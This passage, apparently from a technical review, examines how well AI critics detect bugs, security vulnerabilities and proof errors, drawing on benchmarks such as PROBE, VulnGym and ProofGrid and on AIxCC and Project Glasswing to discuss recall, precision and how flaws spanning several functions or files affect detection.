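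The list still contains mistakes. The researchers checked 100 of the bugs by hand and rejected 12. An AI agent rejected 17 of the same 100, but only 6 of these were among the researchers' 12. Since the two checks agreed little more than chance would predict, the researchers kept every bug. If 12% of the whole list is wrong, and the best agent reported none of the wrong entries, its true recall would be about 24% instead of 20.8%.

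Scoring also requires deciding whether an agent's report matches a reference bug. A program first discards pairs with little overlap in location, wording or code. Gemini 3.5 Flash (2026) then judges whether fixing the root cause of either bug would also fix the other. In each of five test runs, it found 65 or 66 of the 67 matches that experts had confirmed and added at most one false match. Errors this small could not have left many successful finds uncounted.

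### One session or many

The full harness, which divided the files into 740 groups and gave each its own session, raised recall from under 1% to nearly 8%. But it also included longer instructions and much more information, so Paina and colleagues tested an intermediate version that kept the 740 groups but gave each session only a short prompt, like the one for a whole repository.

To form the groups, a program scored each file by its length, its number of functions and its connections to other files. Connections counted most, with each function in another file that called the file or was called by it adding as much to the score as 60 lines of code. The highest-scoring files each got their own session. The program grouped the rest by directory into groups of up to about 60,000 tokens, typically with seven files each.

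In the full harness, the agent also received a description of the project, the text of its assigned files, and excerpts from functions in other files that call this code or are called by it. Its instructions were to find as many bugs as possible, and specifically to look for cases where a caller and the function it calls make different assumptions.

| Setup | Model | Reports | Reports per session | Recall | Precision |
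|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One session per repository | Claude Sonnet 5 | 86 | 4.3 | 0.6% | 17.4% |
| One session per repository | GPT-5.6 Luna | 65 | 3.3 | 0.9% | 32.3% |
| 740 sessions, short prompt | Claude Sonnet 5 | 1,656 | 2.2 | 5.3% | 8.0% |
| 740 sessions, short prompt | GPT-5.6 Luna | 1,826 | 2.5 | 5.8% | 8.3% |
| 740 sessions, full harness | Claude Sonnet 5 | 3,472 | 4.7 | 7.9% | 5.8% |
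| 740 sessions, full harness | GPT-5.6 Luna | 2,774 | 3.7 | 7.6% | 7.0% |

The agents' low recall may be due to stopping early rather than to a whole repository being too much for one session. Luna filed only 65 reports across all 20 repositories, so its recall could not have exceeded 2.6% even if each report had matched a different reference bug. Its reports were also much more likely to match a reference bug than those from the full harness, which would be unexpected if the amount of code had overwhelmed the model.

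Agents filed a similar number of reports per session in all three setups. They filed three or four on a whole repository and two to five on a small group of files. Similarly, the pull-request reviewer found about the same number of issues however many there were. If agents tend to stop after a handful of findings, dividing the work raises recall mainly by adding sessions.

Length may still matter, since an agent with more code to read may leave more of it unread. Luna's single sessions cost about $1 in total, compared with $18 for the divided search with the same kind of prompt, so Luna probably examined much less code in the single sessions. The researchers did not run 37 whole-repository sessions on each project, which would have been a useful control because it matches the total of 740 sessions without dividing the files. They also did not tell a single session to continue until it had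 read everything.

The full harness changed both the instructions and the information the agents received, so it is also hard to tell which caused the gain. Sonnet filed twice as many reports as with the short prompt, and its recall rose by half. Some of that gain could come from being asked for more bugs. The researchers do not report whether the excerpts from other files helped the agents find more cross-component flaws.

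### More capable models and more effort

With the full harness, the researchers ran nine models on all 20 repositories, some of them at several levels of reasoning effort. These are some of the results:

| Model and effort | Reports | Recall | Precision | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, high | 8,285 | 20.8% | 6.7% | $1,185 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, extra high | 6,636 | 17.3% | 7.1% | $131 |
| Muse Spark 1.3, high | 8,372 | 15.9% | 4.8% | $164 |
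| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, high | 5,019 | 15.2% | 8.1% | $73 |
| GPT-5.4, medium | 4,204 | 11.0% | 6.9% | $655 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, medium | 3,472 | 7.9% | 5.8% | $421 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, low | 2,027 | 5.3% | 6.5% | $8 |

Recall rose with the number of reports (a correlation of 0.94), while precision stayed below 9% for every model. Raising the effort setting had the same effect as using a stronger model. Luna filed more than three times as many reports at its highest setting as at its lowest, and each report was about as likely to match. A tenth model, Claude Opus 5, audited only five repositories because of its cost. It found 21.2% of their bugs, while Sol found 20.9% at medium effort and 24.0% at high effort.

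Some of the models may have seen the fixes during training, which would inflate their recall. The researchers checked for this by testing whether agents found more of the bugs that maintainers had fixed earlier, and found no clear difference. The test cannot rule out prior exposure for three models released after the study period, because their training data may include every fix.

### Repository size

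Recall was not clearly lower on larger repositories. The researchers did not analyse the effect of size, but they published each repository's length and each model's recall on it. The rank correlation between length and recall is about −0.25, which is weak and could easily be chance with only 20 repositories. It weakens to about −0.13 without the three repositories that had six or fewer reference bugs.

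Agents found very different shares of the bugs in projects of similar size. Averaged over the configurations that covered all 20 repositories, they found 22.7% of the bugs in fontTools, a font library of 122,000 lines, but 6.2% of those in pdf.js, a PDF viewer of 115,000 lines. Their worst result was 3.0%, on sqlglot, a SQL parser of only 50,000 lines.

These figures come from the full harness, which assigns more sessions to larger repositories, ranging from 5 to 90. An agent working on a large repository therefore did not necessarily have more code to check per session. The researchers did not publish recall by repository for the single-session setup, where repository size would be more likely to affect it.

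### What the agents reported instead

Most of the reports that matched nothing on the list still described real bugs. The AI panel, which tried to demonstrate each bug by running the code, put the share at 84%, but that may be somewhat high. One of the researchers graded 180 reports, including some that matched the list, without seeing the panel's verdicts. The researcher was unsure about 43 and confirmed 103 of the other 137, or 75%. Among the same 180, the panel confirmed 86% of the reports it reached a verdict on. Whenever both reached a verdict and disagreed, the panel had accepted a report that the researcher rejected.

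Agents and maintainers tended to find different kinds of bugs. Wrong arithmetic and comparisons made up a larger share of the agents' reports than of the maintainers' fixes. Missing branches, where a program handles some supported kinds of input but omits another, made up 7.7% of the agents' reports and 18.0% of the maintainers' fixes. That share was low because agents reported so many other bugs, even though they reported about 400 missing branches per run on average.

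It is tempting to read this as a weakness on cross-component flaws, but the type of a bug is only an indirect sign of its span. Consider a function with a missing branch:

```python
def parse_size(text):
    if text.endswith("KB"):
        return int(text[:-2]) * 1_000
    if text.endswith("MB"):
        return int(text[:-2]) * 1_000_000
    raise ValueError(text)
```

If a comment in the function lists gigabytes as supported, a reader can see the flaw from the function alone, and the flaw's span is one. If the only sign of the flaw is that another file produces sizes such as "2GB", the span is two. A wrong comparison can also have a span of two if the correct limit appears in another file.

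Results are mixed even for the bug types that seem most likely to involve several components. Agents reported proportionally fewer cases in which a caller failed to pass on information that another function needed (0.7% against 2.0%), but proportionally more in which code changed data shared with other code (2.6% against 1.1%). *PROBE* records only one main location for each bug, so its data cannot show directly whether recall falls as span rises.

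Some bugs are hard to find just by reading code. Bugs that appear only in a particular environment, such as one version of a dependency, made up 10.8% of the maintainers' fixes and 4.7% of the agents' reports. Another 3.8% of the fixes and 0.7% of the reports involved bugs that required someone to look at the program's output or use its interface. Paina and colleagues suggest that agents might find more of these bugs if they used the software as its users do.

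### Running more agents

If agents missed bugs at random, running several of them would solve much of the problem. Muse Spark found 15.9% of the reference bugs in an average run. Five independent runs with that recall would together find

1 − (1 − 0.159)<sup>5</sup> ≈ 58%.

Its five runs together found 26.7% of the reference bugs, and each run found mostly the same ones.

Different models also tend to miss the same bugs. The researchers sorted the reference bugs by how many of nine Luna runs had found each one. On average, another model had a 5% chance of finding a bug that no Luna run found and an 87% chance of finding one that all nine found. If the models had picked bugs at random within each type, the chance would have been between 12% and 17% in every group. A second critic from another company may therefore add far fewer new bugs than its recall alone would suggest.

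Repeated runs produced many new findings, but few of these matched the reference set. On average, only 57% of the findings in one Luna run also appeared in another. Luna had made 5,689 distinct findings after five runs and 7,472 after ten. Keeping only the findings that appeared in all ten runs raised precision from 7.0% to 10.5% but lowered recall.

The researchers fitted a statistical model in which each possible finding has its own probability of appearing in a run. A few findings appear almost every time, while many others appear rarely. In the best-fitting version, the number of distinct findings has no upper limit. It eventually grows in proportion to *r*<sup>0.29</sup>, where *r* is the number of runs, so doubling the runs adds about 22%.

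But a repository has a limited number of real bugs. If it contains *U* bugs and the agents have reported *K* distinct findings, then when *K* is larger than *U*, a fraction of at least 1 − *U*/*K* of the findings must be false. If *K* kept growing without limit, nearly all the findings would eventually be false. This is an extrapolation from ten runs, and the researchers do not know *U*, so they cannot say when that would happen.

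### AIxCC and planted vulnerabilities

AI systems have done much better in some searches for security flaws. For the AI Cyber Challenge (AIxCC), run by the US defence research agency DARPA, teams built systems that used LLMs to find and patch vulnerabilities without human help. The targets were real C and Java projects, according to *SoK* (2026), a study of the competition. For the final in August 2025, the organisers planted 70 vulnerabilities in 54 million lines of code. The systems found 54 of the 70 vulnerabilities (77%), according to DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation*.

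That figure is not directly comparable with *PROBE*'s 20.8%. It counts a flaw as found if any team's system found it, so a single system's recall may have been much lower. The flaws were also security vulnerabilities, which a system can often confirm by finding an input that makes the program crash. Only $82,000 of the $359,000 the teams spent on computing and LLMs went to the LLMs, so the systems may have relied heavily on other methods, such as running programs on large numbers of automatically generated inputs.

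The systems also found 18 real vulnerabilities that the organisers had not planted. DARPA reported that 12 were in Java projects and 6 in C projects. These discoveries can't be used to measure recall, because nobody knows how many other real vulnerabilities the 54 million lines contained.

### Project Glasswing

The same problem arises on a much larger scale with Project Glasswing. Anthropic began the project in April 2026 to find vulnerabilities in widely used software with its model Claude Mythos Preview. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), about 50 partner organisations found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities in roughly the first month. Cloudflare, which runs internet infrastructure, found 2,000 bugs in its own systems and judged the model's false-alarm rate to be lower than that of human testers.

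Anthropic also scanned open-source projects itself. By 2 November, its models had flagged 37,966 possible vulnerabilities, according to its public dashboard (Anthropic, 2026). Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 and confirmed 6,009, or 94.2%. Anthropic had reported 5,087 to the projects' maintainers, who had patched 629. Checking and reporting findings takes far more human time than producing them, so the small number of patches does not mean the unpatched findings are false.

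The 94.2% measures precision, and it may not apply to the findings still awaiting review. Anthropic gives priority to those that appear most serious, so the reviewed findings are not a random sample. The confirmed total includes duplicates and real bugs that maintainers do not intend to fix (Anthropic, *About this dashboard*, 2026). In November the company lowered its count of reported findings after discovering that many were duplicates of one another.

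Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, compared Anthropic's records with maintainers' judgements. Among findings rated by both Claude and maintainers, Claude rated 91.5% as high or critical in severity, while maintainers rated 51.3% that way. He also cites the maintainer of curl, a data-transfer program, who received five reports and judged one to be a vulnerability, one an ordinary bug, and three false alarms. Garrity works for a company that sells vulnerability information, and curl is only one project, but his comparison is a reason not to treat every confirmed finding as a serious flaw.

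Some of the discovered flaws appear to span several components. In NSS, a security library used by Firefox, the program allowed for 22 extensions to an encrypted connection, but there were 23. The limit and the list of extensions can each look correct until someone compares them. Other flaws appear to be local, such as a check in the mapping program MapServer that used the wrong counter. The dashboard does not record whether a flaw is local or spans components, so it cannot show which kind the models are more likely to miss.

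### Why a large count does not give recall

The dashboard doesn't show how many vulnerabilities the projects that Anthropic scanned contained, so we can't calculate recall from it. The 6,009 confirmed findings would represent a recall of about 60% if there were 10,000 vulnerabilities, but about 6% if there were 100,000.

*PROBE* shows that an agent can miss most of the bugs that maintainers fixed even when most of its reports are correct. At medium effort, GPT-5.6 Sol filed 6,675 reports, and judges confirmed 95% of the sampled reports on which they reached a verdict. Allowing for some duplicates, it probably found about 6,000 real bugs in 20 repositories, but it missed 83% of the bugs that maintainers fixed.

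A later search can put an upper limit on the recall of an earlier one. Mozilla found 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150 with Mythos Preview, which Anthropic says is more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with Claude Opus 4.6. The earlier search therefore found at most 27, and if the 271 were already present in Firefox 148, its recall was at most about 9%. The true limit could be higher, because some of the 271 may have been introduced later and Mozilla may have searched harder the second time. There is no comparable limit for Mythos Preview until someone searches the same code again and finds vulnerabilities it missed.

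Anthropic could estimate recall for its open-source scans with the method behind *PROBE*. It would keep the full list of findings from each scan, wait for others to discover vulnerabilities in the same version of the code, and count how many were already on its list. The company publishes a cryptographic fingerprint of each finding it has reported or plans to report, so outsiders can later verify what it had found. But the public list has only 7,349 entries and leaves out thousands of findings still awaiting review, so outsiders could not tell whether the models had missed a vulnerability that isn't on the list.

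## Does detection fall as a flaw crosses more functions and files?

Detection probably falls as a flaw crosses more functions and files, but the direct evidence is weak. In *VulnGym*, which records the route each flaw takes through a program, agents found a smaller share of the flaws with longer routes. They found so few flaws in total that much of the difference could be chance. Agents also often failed to reach the relevant code, a search failure that may have little to do with how many functions and files a flaw crosses.

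### Flaws as paths

Security researchers often describe a cross-component flaw as a path. It starts at an *entry point*, where a request from outside reaches the program, and ends at a *critical operation*, where the harm occurs. In this program for storing notes, the path runs through three files:

```python
# routes.py
def delete_note(request):
    archive.remove(request.note_id)

# archive.py
def remove(note_id):
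    log("removing", note_id)
    storage.erase(note_id)

# storage.py
def erase(note_id):
    del notes[note_id]
```

The program deletes a note without checking that it belongs to the user who requested the deletion. Each function would be fine if one of the others made the check, so a reader has to see all three to know that none does. The flaw therefore has a span of three. If `archive.py` had a comment requiring callers to check ownership first, a reader would need only `routes.py` and `archive.py` to find the flaw. Its span would fall to two, although the path would be the same length.

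Longer paths should be harder to follow because each link adds a chance of error. If a critic follows each link correctly with probability *q*, and the links are independent, it follows all *k* links with probability *q*<sup>*k*</sup>. With *q* at 90%, the chance of following the whole path is 48% for seven links, 43% for eight and 39% for nine. Real links are not equally hard, and a critic can sometimes guess where a path ends without following it. But if compounding errors were the only problem, one extra link would make only a modest difference.

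### Path length and recall

*VulnGym* contains 184 security advisories that describe real vulnerabilities in 23 popular open-source repositories. Some flaws can be reached from several entry points, so the benchmark includes 408 paths. Two reviewers checked each path independently, and a third settled disagreements.

In the main task, an agent receives the vulnerable repository and the advisory's title and description. It has to report the entry point, the critical operation and the steps between them. It gets credit for an advisory if, for at least one path, it places both the entry point and the critical operation within five lines of the right location. The steps between them do not affect this score.

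The researchers sorted the flaws into three levels by path length. Qwen3.5-9B (February 2026), a small open model, found 6.36% of the flaws with paths of up to seven steps, 3.23% of those with eight, and none of those with nine or more. The 27-billion-parameter version found more at every level, but its detection rate also fell as paths got longer, to 12.9% for paths of nine or more steps. Two versions smaller than the 9B found some of the flaws with paths of up to seven steps and none with longer paths.

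The percentages for Qwen3.5-9B correspond to 7 of 110 advisories, 1 of 31 and 0 of 31. At the two harder levels, one advisory changes the score by 3.2 points. Even if the model's true success rate were 6.36% at every level, it would find none of 31 advisories about 13% of the time. The other Qwen models show the same decline, which makes chance a less likely explanation, but they are closely related and were tested on the same flaws.

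Path length may also be correlated with other kinds of difficulty. The three levels contain different flaws, and the researchers did not match them for repository size or vulnerability type. Nine-step paths may come from larger programs, where any flaw would be harder to find. Path length is also only a rough guide to how many functions and files a flaw crosses, since several steps can be in one function.

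The researchers also tested three stronger models, each with three agent programs that let it search and read files. These are the numbers of advisories that each combination found, out of the 31 at the hardest level:

| Model | Claude Code | OpenHands | MiniSWE |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 3 | 7 | 5 |
| GLM-5.2 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| MiniMax-M3 | 4 | 5 | 5 |

The best result was 7 of 31, or 22.58% (95% confidence interval roughly 11% to 40%). DeepSeek-V4-Flash found more than twice as many flaws with OpenHands as with Claude Code on the same paths. The researchers did not run these nine agents on the easier levels, so their results cannot show whether stronger agents also get worse as paths get longer. They tested no leading closed model from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google.

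The same agents would probably do worse as critics, because they would have no advisory describing the flaw.

### Supplying the ends of the path

The nine agents' failures suggest that finding the right code was a large part of the problem. Of 347 failures, 27% named neither of the right files, and another 30% named at least one but gave the wrong lines for both the entry point and the critical operation. In 23%, the agent located only the critical operation, and in 9% only the entry point. The other 11% contained no usable answer.

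Because the score depends only on the two ends, every failure counts as a failure to locate something, even if the cause was faulty reasoning. An agent that finds the critical operation but not the entry point may have been unable to trace the path backward. If it finds neither end, it is more likely to have looked in the wrong place.

To test whether agents could find the entry point and the critical operation separately, the researchers gave them one and asked for the other. Even with half the answer, the best score was only 18.6% for locating entry points and 30.2% for locating critical operations. DeepSeek-V4-Flash with OpenHands had found both ends of 15.2% of the paths in the main task, but it located only 2.3% of the entry points when given the critical operation. The advisory's description may have been a better guide than one exact location, since the paper lists only the operation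 as the input for this task.

When agents received both ends and had to fill in the steps between them, the best path similarity was still only 36.37%. This measure counts the fewest insertions, deletions and substitutions that would turn the agent's path into the reference path, divides by the length of the longer path, and subtracts the result from one. If the reference path has nine steps and an agent lists all nine in order but adds nine others, its similarity is

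1 − 9/18 = 50%.

An agent can therefore understand a flaw completely and still score badly because it lists more steps than the reviewers did. GLM-5.2 with MiniSWE, the agent with the best similarity, recovered 49.5% of the intermediate steps, and 23.3% of the steps it listed were correct, so it must have listed about twice as many steps as the reference paths contained. These extra steps explain part of the low score, but the agent also missed about half of the reference steps.

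This task comes close to measuring the effect of span, because the agent no longer has to search for the ends of the path. But the researchers ran it only on the longest paths. Running it on short paths too would show whether tracing gets harder as paths grow.

### Adding callers and callees

Another way to study cross-component flaws is to choose one function and vary how much of the surrounding program the model can see. VulEval, a benchmark that Wen and colleagues introduced in 2024, supplies a function's *callers*, which call it, and its *callees*, which it calls. *Benchmarking LLMs and LLM-based Agents in Practical Vulnerability Detection for Code Repositories* (Yildiz, Teo and colleagues, 2025) reports that models did somewhat better with this context in VulEval and a similar benchmark, but still performed poorly. VulEval treats callers and callees as relevant only if they were modified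 in the same commit as the function, so it can leave out code that a reviewer needs.

Yildiz and colleagues built their own benchmark, JITVul, from 879 known vulnerabilities. Each appears as a pair: the vulnerable function and the same function after the fix. A model gets a pair right only if it calls the first vulnerable and the second safe. The researchers compared a model that saw only the function, one that also saw the five callers and callees with the most similar wording, and an agent that could look up callers, callees and definitions as needed. The percentage of pairs that each got right was:

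| What the model could see | GPT-4o, basic prompt | GPT-4o, step by step | GPT-4o-mini, basic prompt | GPT-4o-mini, step by step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function only | 1.0 | 15.0 | 3.4 | 3.4 |
| Callers and callees added | 1.0 | 18.7 | 2.1 | 4.9 |
| Agent with lookup tools | 17.6 | 19.1 | 12.6 | 16.8 |

With the basic prompt, tools raised GPT-4o's score by 16.6 points. But telling it to reason step by step, without giving it more code, raised the score by 14 points. Much of the agent's advantage may therefore come from reasoning before it answers, which agents do by design. When GPT-4o reasoned step by step in every condition, adding callers and callees raised its score by 3.6 points, and replacing them with lookup tools raised it by another 0.5. The smaller model gained much more from tools.

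All of these scores are consistent with guessing. A model that labels each function vulnerable at random with probability *p* gets a pair right with probability *p*(1 − *p*), which is at most 25%, when *p* is one half, and it gets the pair backward just as often. The best score in the study was 20.2%, and Yildiz and colleagues report that backward answers typically became more common as correct ones did. A score below 25% does not prove that a model is guessing, since models tend to give two nearly identical functions the same label. But a higher score may partly mean that the model has stopped labelling almost everything vulnerable.

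JITVul also cannot show how detection changes with span, because nobody has labelled which of its flaws cross functions. The researchers tried to label them by hand but found it too laborious. Its cases come from a dataset of vulnerabilities that were each fixed by changing a single function, so many of the flaws may sit within one function.

### A figure that concerns length

*CTX-Coder* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) states that functions within three steps of each other in a chain of calls can total 600 to 900 lines, and that accuracy falls below 5% once the code exceeds 300 lines. It concludes that real code far exceeds what current LLM-based methods can handle. The 5% figure concerns code length, so it does not show that models fail once a flaw involves several functions.

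The 5% comes from *If LLMs Would Just Look* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), which tested whether one small model, Llama 3.1 8B, could name the faulty line in a file known to contain a vulnerability. The experiment excluded flaws that span several files. It shows that an old, small model had trouble finding a line in a longer file, but it provides little evidence about flaws that cross functions and files, or about current models.

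Li and colleagues also tested a model on a single program with a vulnerability inserted at line 70. The model wrongly blamed lines 18, 82 and 92, but it identified the flaw when told to pay attention to line 70. The same instruction did not make it raise a false alarm when line 70 was sound. In this program, the model could evidently recognise the flaw but failed to find it when it had to search.

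Wang and colleagues trained several open models to identify the type of vulnerability, if any, in functions from C and C++ projects, each presented with related functions from the same program. They grouped the results by total lines of code. The F1 score of Qwen2.5-14B (September 2024) fell from 0.77 below 150 lines to 0.58 between 150 and 299 lines, and to 0.54 at 300 lines or more. Across the same groups, Llama 3.1 8B fell from 0.71 to 0.42 to 0.36. Their own model, which processes the related functions separately from the main one, declined less in the middle group but still fell from 0.84 in the shortest group to 0.59 in the longest.

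Longer examples in this dataset may contain more functions as well as more lines, so the decline could come from either. A GPT-4-based method with no training on the task had higher F1 scores in the two longer groups than in the shortest. But its scores were low throughout, between 0.15 and 0.32, and F1 also depends on how many vulnerable functions each group contains.

### Faults between running programs

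A flaw can also involve several programs that run at the same time and exchange messages. *DISTDEBUG-BENCH* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) contains 120 bugs from 11 *distributed systems*, in which programs on different machines work together to store data or coordinate tasks. An agent receives a failure report and the code from before the fix, and must name the blocks of code that caused the failure. The cause spans more than one block in 46% of cases and more than one file in 24%.

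One of the bugs left server C with data that servers A and B lacked. C had recorded a request on its disk, but A and B restarted before receiving it and carried on without it. When C later restarted, it replayed the request. The failure report describes how the servers elect a leader, and agents often searched only the leader-election code. The main cause was in the shutdown function, which kept old data in memory for the next start.

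GPT-6 Astra did best overall, naming an average of 86.1% of the faulty files and 72.6% of the faulty blocks. Claude Opus 5.5 named 84.5% and 71.8%. These scores are much higher than those in *VulnGym*, but the models are stronger, the agents had different evidence, and they did not have to trace a path between two exact locations. As in *VulnGym*, the agents knew that something was wrong.

Jiang and colleagues divided the bugs in a way that helps to separate search from distance. Some reports name the faulty method (a function that belongs to a class), some name only its file or class, and some name neither. Some also contain a *stack trace*, which lists the function calls in progress when the program failed and shows how far the crash was from the fault. For two older models, the average share of faulty lines that they named was:

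| What the report names | Model | Crash in or near the faulty file | Crash in another component |
|---|---|---|---|
| The faulty method | GPT-5.2-Codex | 67% (10 bugs) | 65% (12 bugs) |
| The faulty method | GPT-5.4 | 65% (10 bugs) | 66% (12 bugs) |
| Only its file or class | GPT-5.2-Codex | 42% (8 bugs) | 37% (7 bugs) |
| Only its file or class | GPT-5.4 | 42% (8 bugs) | 24% (7 bugs) |

When the report named the faulty method, it made almost no difference whether the program had crashed nearby or in another component. When the report gave only the file or class, both models did worse, and the distance between the crash and the fault seemed to matter more, though each of those groups has only seven or eight bugs. For the seven bugs where the report named none of the faulty code and the crash was in another component, the two models identified 10% and 15% of the faulty lines.

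The simplest explanation is that distance mainly makes the fault harder to find. But when the report names the method, an agent can also score well without understanding how that method caused a failure elsewhere, because the score measures only whether the agent named the right code. Distance from the crash also differs from span, since a fault far from the crash may be obvious to anyone who reads the right function. Comparing bugs that have one faulty block with those that have several would come closer to measuring span, although understanding a single faulty block can still require reading other code.

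Newer models still find fewer faulty blocks when the bug report lacks clues. Among bugs without a usable stack trace, GPT-6 Astra identified 94.8% of the faulty blocks when the report named the method and 65.6% when it named none of the faulty code. The latter group contained 42 of the 120 bugs, so this comparison is more reliable than those based on seven or eight bugs.

Records of the agents' actions also suggest that search was a problem. Jiang and colleagues examined 80 successful runs, and in 71 of them the final diagnosis included at least one of the first two source files the agent had opened. Agents that began in the wrong place rarely recovered. In one case, the same model searched the same server logs in two runs, and it found the right function when it searched for errors but blamed the wrong code when it searched for messages about leader elections.

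Of 20 GPT-5.4 diagnoses that named none of the faulty blocks, 4 correctly described how the failure happened but blamed a different place where a programmer might have intervened. The other 16 were wrong or incomplete, which could be a failure of search or of reasoning, and the score does not distinguish between them.

### Varying span alone

None of these studies varied a flaw's span while keeping the length of the code fixed. *PROBE* doesn't isolate the effect of span either, because its bug types are only an indirect sign of it. The closest comparison is the Prolog experiment, in which deeper proofs remained harder when every problem had the same input. But that experiment tested whether models could derive a conclusion from given facts, not whether they could notice a flaw.

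A direct test could use the note-deletion program. One version would have a comment in `routes.py` that this function must check ownership, making the missing check a local flaw. Another would have the comment in `archive.py`, and a third would have no comment, so a reader would need all three functions. Researchers could add unrelated code to make every version the same length. They could then ask some critics about note deletion and ask others to find any bug. The first group's results would show the effect of span with most of the search removed, and the difference between the groups would show how much having to search affects detection.

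## How well do critics check long proofs?

AI critics find most of the known errors in competition proofs but miss 40% or more of those in research mathematics. Research proofs are often longer, but the evidence does not show that length is the main reason for the difference. Proofs are a useful test case because each step depends on earlier ones. A false lemma can invalidate every result that relies on it, whereas a program with a bug in one function may still mostly work.

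### How far an error reaches

An error that is easy to see can still undermine a paper's main result. Suppose one line of a lemma on page 5 has a sign error. A reader can see the error from that line alone, so its span is one, but the main theorem on page 58 may be false because of it. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) collects papers that their authors later corrected. In one, the proof of Lemma 5 didn't account for one of two equations that define a set, and the author no longer knew whether the main result was true. In another, a colleague found a mistake in the calculations for Lemma 4.1, but the main results still held after it was corrected.

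Proofs also contain cross-component flaws. An AI-written solution to a problem from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad showed that a set *S* cannot contain both *d* and −*d*. A later lemma treated this as proof that all the nonzero numbers in *S* had the same sign. The set {1, −2} satisfies the first statement but not the second. To see the flaw, a critic has to compare the lemma with what the earlier passage proved.

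Other flaws are omissions, so there is no false line to find. First Proof is a project in which mathematicians give AI systems questions from their own research. In one answer, a model correctly showed how to smooth a surface near each of its corners, but never checked that the separate pieces fit together. *Failure Modes of Large Language Models on Research-Level Mathematics* (Banerjee and Bhattacharjee, 2026) calls this a local-to-global gap. In another First Proof answer, a model asserted a false claim, called it a fundamental result, and reasoned correctly from it to a wrong conclusion.

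Banerjee and Bhattacharjee built a tool to catch unsupported claims of this kind. It searched for phrases such as "well-known" and "standard argument", then used a model to judge whether the claim needed a proof. The tool found an unsupported claim in four of eight proofs by Gemini 2.5 Flash, but when Banerjee and Bhattacharjee read the proofs themselves, they found one in each. The tool missed cases without these phrases, such as a real theorem applied where its conditions did not hold. Eight proofs are too few to estimate how often critics miss such claims.

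### Rejecting a proof and locating its error

Judging that a proof is wrong is usually easier than locating every error in it. If a critic finds each error with probability *r*, independently, it will find at least one of *m* errors with probability

1 − (1 − *r*)<sup>*m*</sup>.

With *r* at 54%, the critic would reject a proof with one error 54% of the time and a proof with two errors 79% of the time, so the flawed proofs with the fewest errors are the hardest to reject.

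Critics have more trouble accepting a correct proof as it gets longer. If a critic wrongly objects to each sound step with probability *f*, it accepts a correct proof of *n* steps with probability (1 − *f*)<sup>*n*</sup>. With *f* at 1%, it accepts 74% of correct proofs with 30 steps and almost none with 800. Real critics do not judge every step independently, but a false-alarm rate that is harmless in a short proof can still lead them to reject a correct long one.

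A critic can also reject a flawed proof for the wrong reason. Arkoudas and Batzoglou (2026), in *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism*, measured how often this happens. Their benchmark, ProofGrid, consists of logic tasks whose answers a program can check. In one task, 24 models read 300 short proofs, half of them flawed. Each model had to say whether a proof was correct and, if not, identify its first error. These are some of the results:

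| Model | Correct verdict | Correct verdict and first error |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (2026) | 97% | 94% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 94% | 92% |
| o3 (April 2025) | 92% | 82% |
| Llama 3.1 405B (July 2024) | 69% | 60% |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 51% | 23% |

GPT-4o's verdicts were no better than chance, and its score fell by more than half when it also had to identify the error. Some weak models mostly gave the same verdict. DeepSeek-V3 rejected 291 of the 300 proofs, while Llama 3.1 405B accepted 84% of them. The best models lost only two or three points when they also had to find the error, so their verdicts on short proofs in this notation were usually correct and based on sound reasons.

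### Three sets of flawed proofs

The best comparison for proofs in ordinary mathematical prose comes from Barkallah and colleagues at Stanford University. They tested a method that checks a proof block by block against a critic that reads the whole proof at once. The results below are for the whole-proof critic, and the next section describes the block-by-block method.

The first dataset, Hard2Verify, contains 200 proofs that AI models wrote for 80 problems at the level of mathematical olympiads and the Putnam, a competition for university students. The proofs average about nine steps, and each step is labeled correct or incorrect. A step that relies on an earlier error counts as wrong even if its own reasoning is sound. If the fourth of ten steps is false and all the later ones depend on it, the proof has seven wrong steps but only one original mistake. Mistakes that affect many later steps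 therefore count more toward recall on this dataset.

The team built the second dataset, ArxivMathGradingBench, from papers posted to the preprint server arXiv between 2023 and 2025. They searched the papers' revision notes for mentions of a corrected lemma, theorem or proposition, first with a text search and then with a language model. They checked the results by hand until they had 100 papers, with 109 known errors. A critic reads the original PDF and lists where it finds errors. It gets credit for naming the right place, such as "Lemma 5", even if its objection is mistaken.

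FirstProofGradingBench comes from the second round of First Proof, in which two or three mathematicians refereed each AI-written proof. The Stanford team began with 39 proofs and dropped those by one of the four AI systems, whose proofs each contained many errors. They kept only proofs that every referee considered essentially flawless or in need of major revision. This left 3 correct proofs and 13 flawed ones containing 24 errors in total. To get credit, a critic must object to the right passage for the right reason.

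| Dataset | What the critic must report | Model and number of runs | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard2Verify | Each wrong step | GPT-5.4 mini, eight runs | About 90% |
| ArxivMathGradingBench | The location of each known error | GPT-5.4 mini, eight runs | About 60% |
| FirstProofGradingBench | The passage and what is wrong with it | GPT-5.5, one run | 54% |

When a critic ran eight times, the researchers counted an error as found if any run reported it. This raises recall but also includes every false alarm. On the research papers, the critic made several reports per paper that matched no known error. Some were probably real errors that the authors had not noticed or mentioned. In the First Proof test, 76% of the reports matched an error on the referees' list. Barkallah and colleagues treat that list as complete, but the two or three referees could have missed some errors, so the true precision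 may be higher.

### Why the drop may not be due to length

Longer proofs may not explain the fall from 90% to 54%, because the datasets differ in many other ways. Competition problems use a limited body of mathematics, while checking a research proof may require specialised definitions and earlier papers. The researchers considered the First Proof task so much harder that they switched to a stronger model, set it to high reasoning effort and let it search the web. It still found a smaller share of the errors than the weaker model found in the arXiv papers.

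The different number of runs probably explains little of that gap, because additional runs barely raised the whole-proof critic's recall on the First Proof errors. However, the result is imprecise because there were only 24 errors. Recall of 54%, or about 13 errors, has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 35% to 72%.

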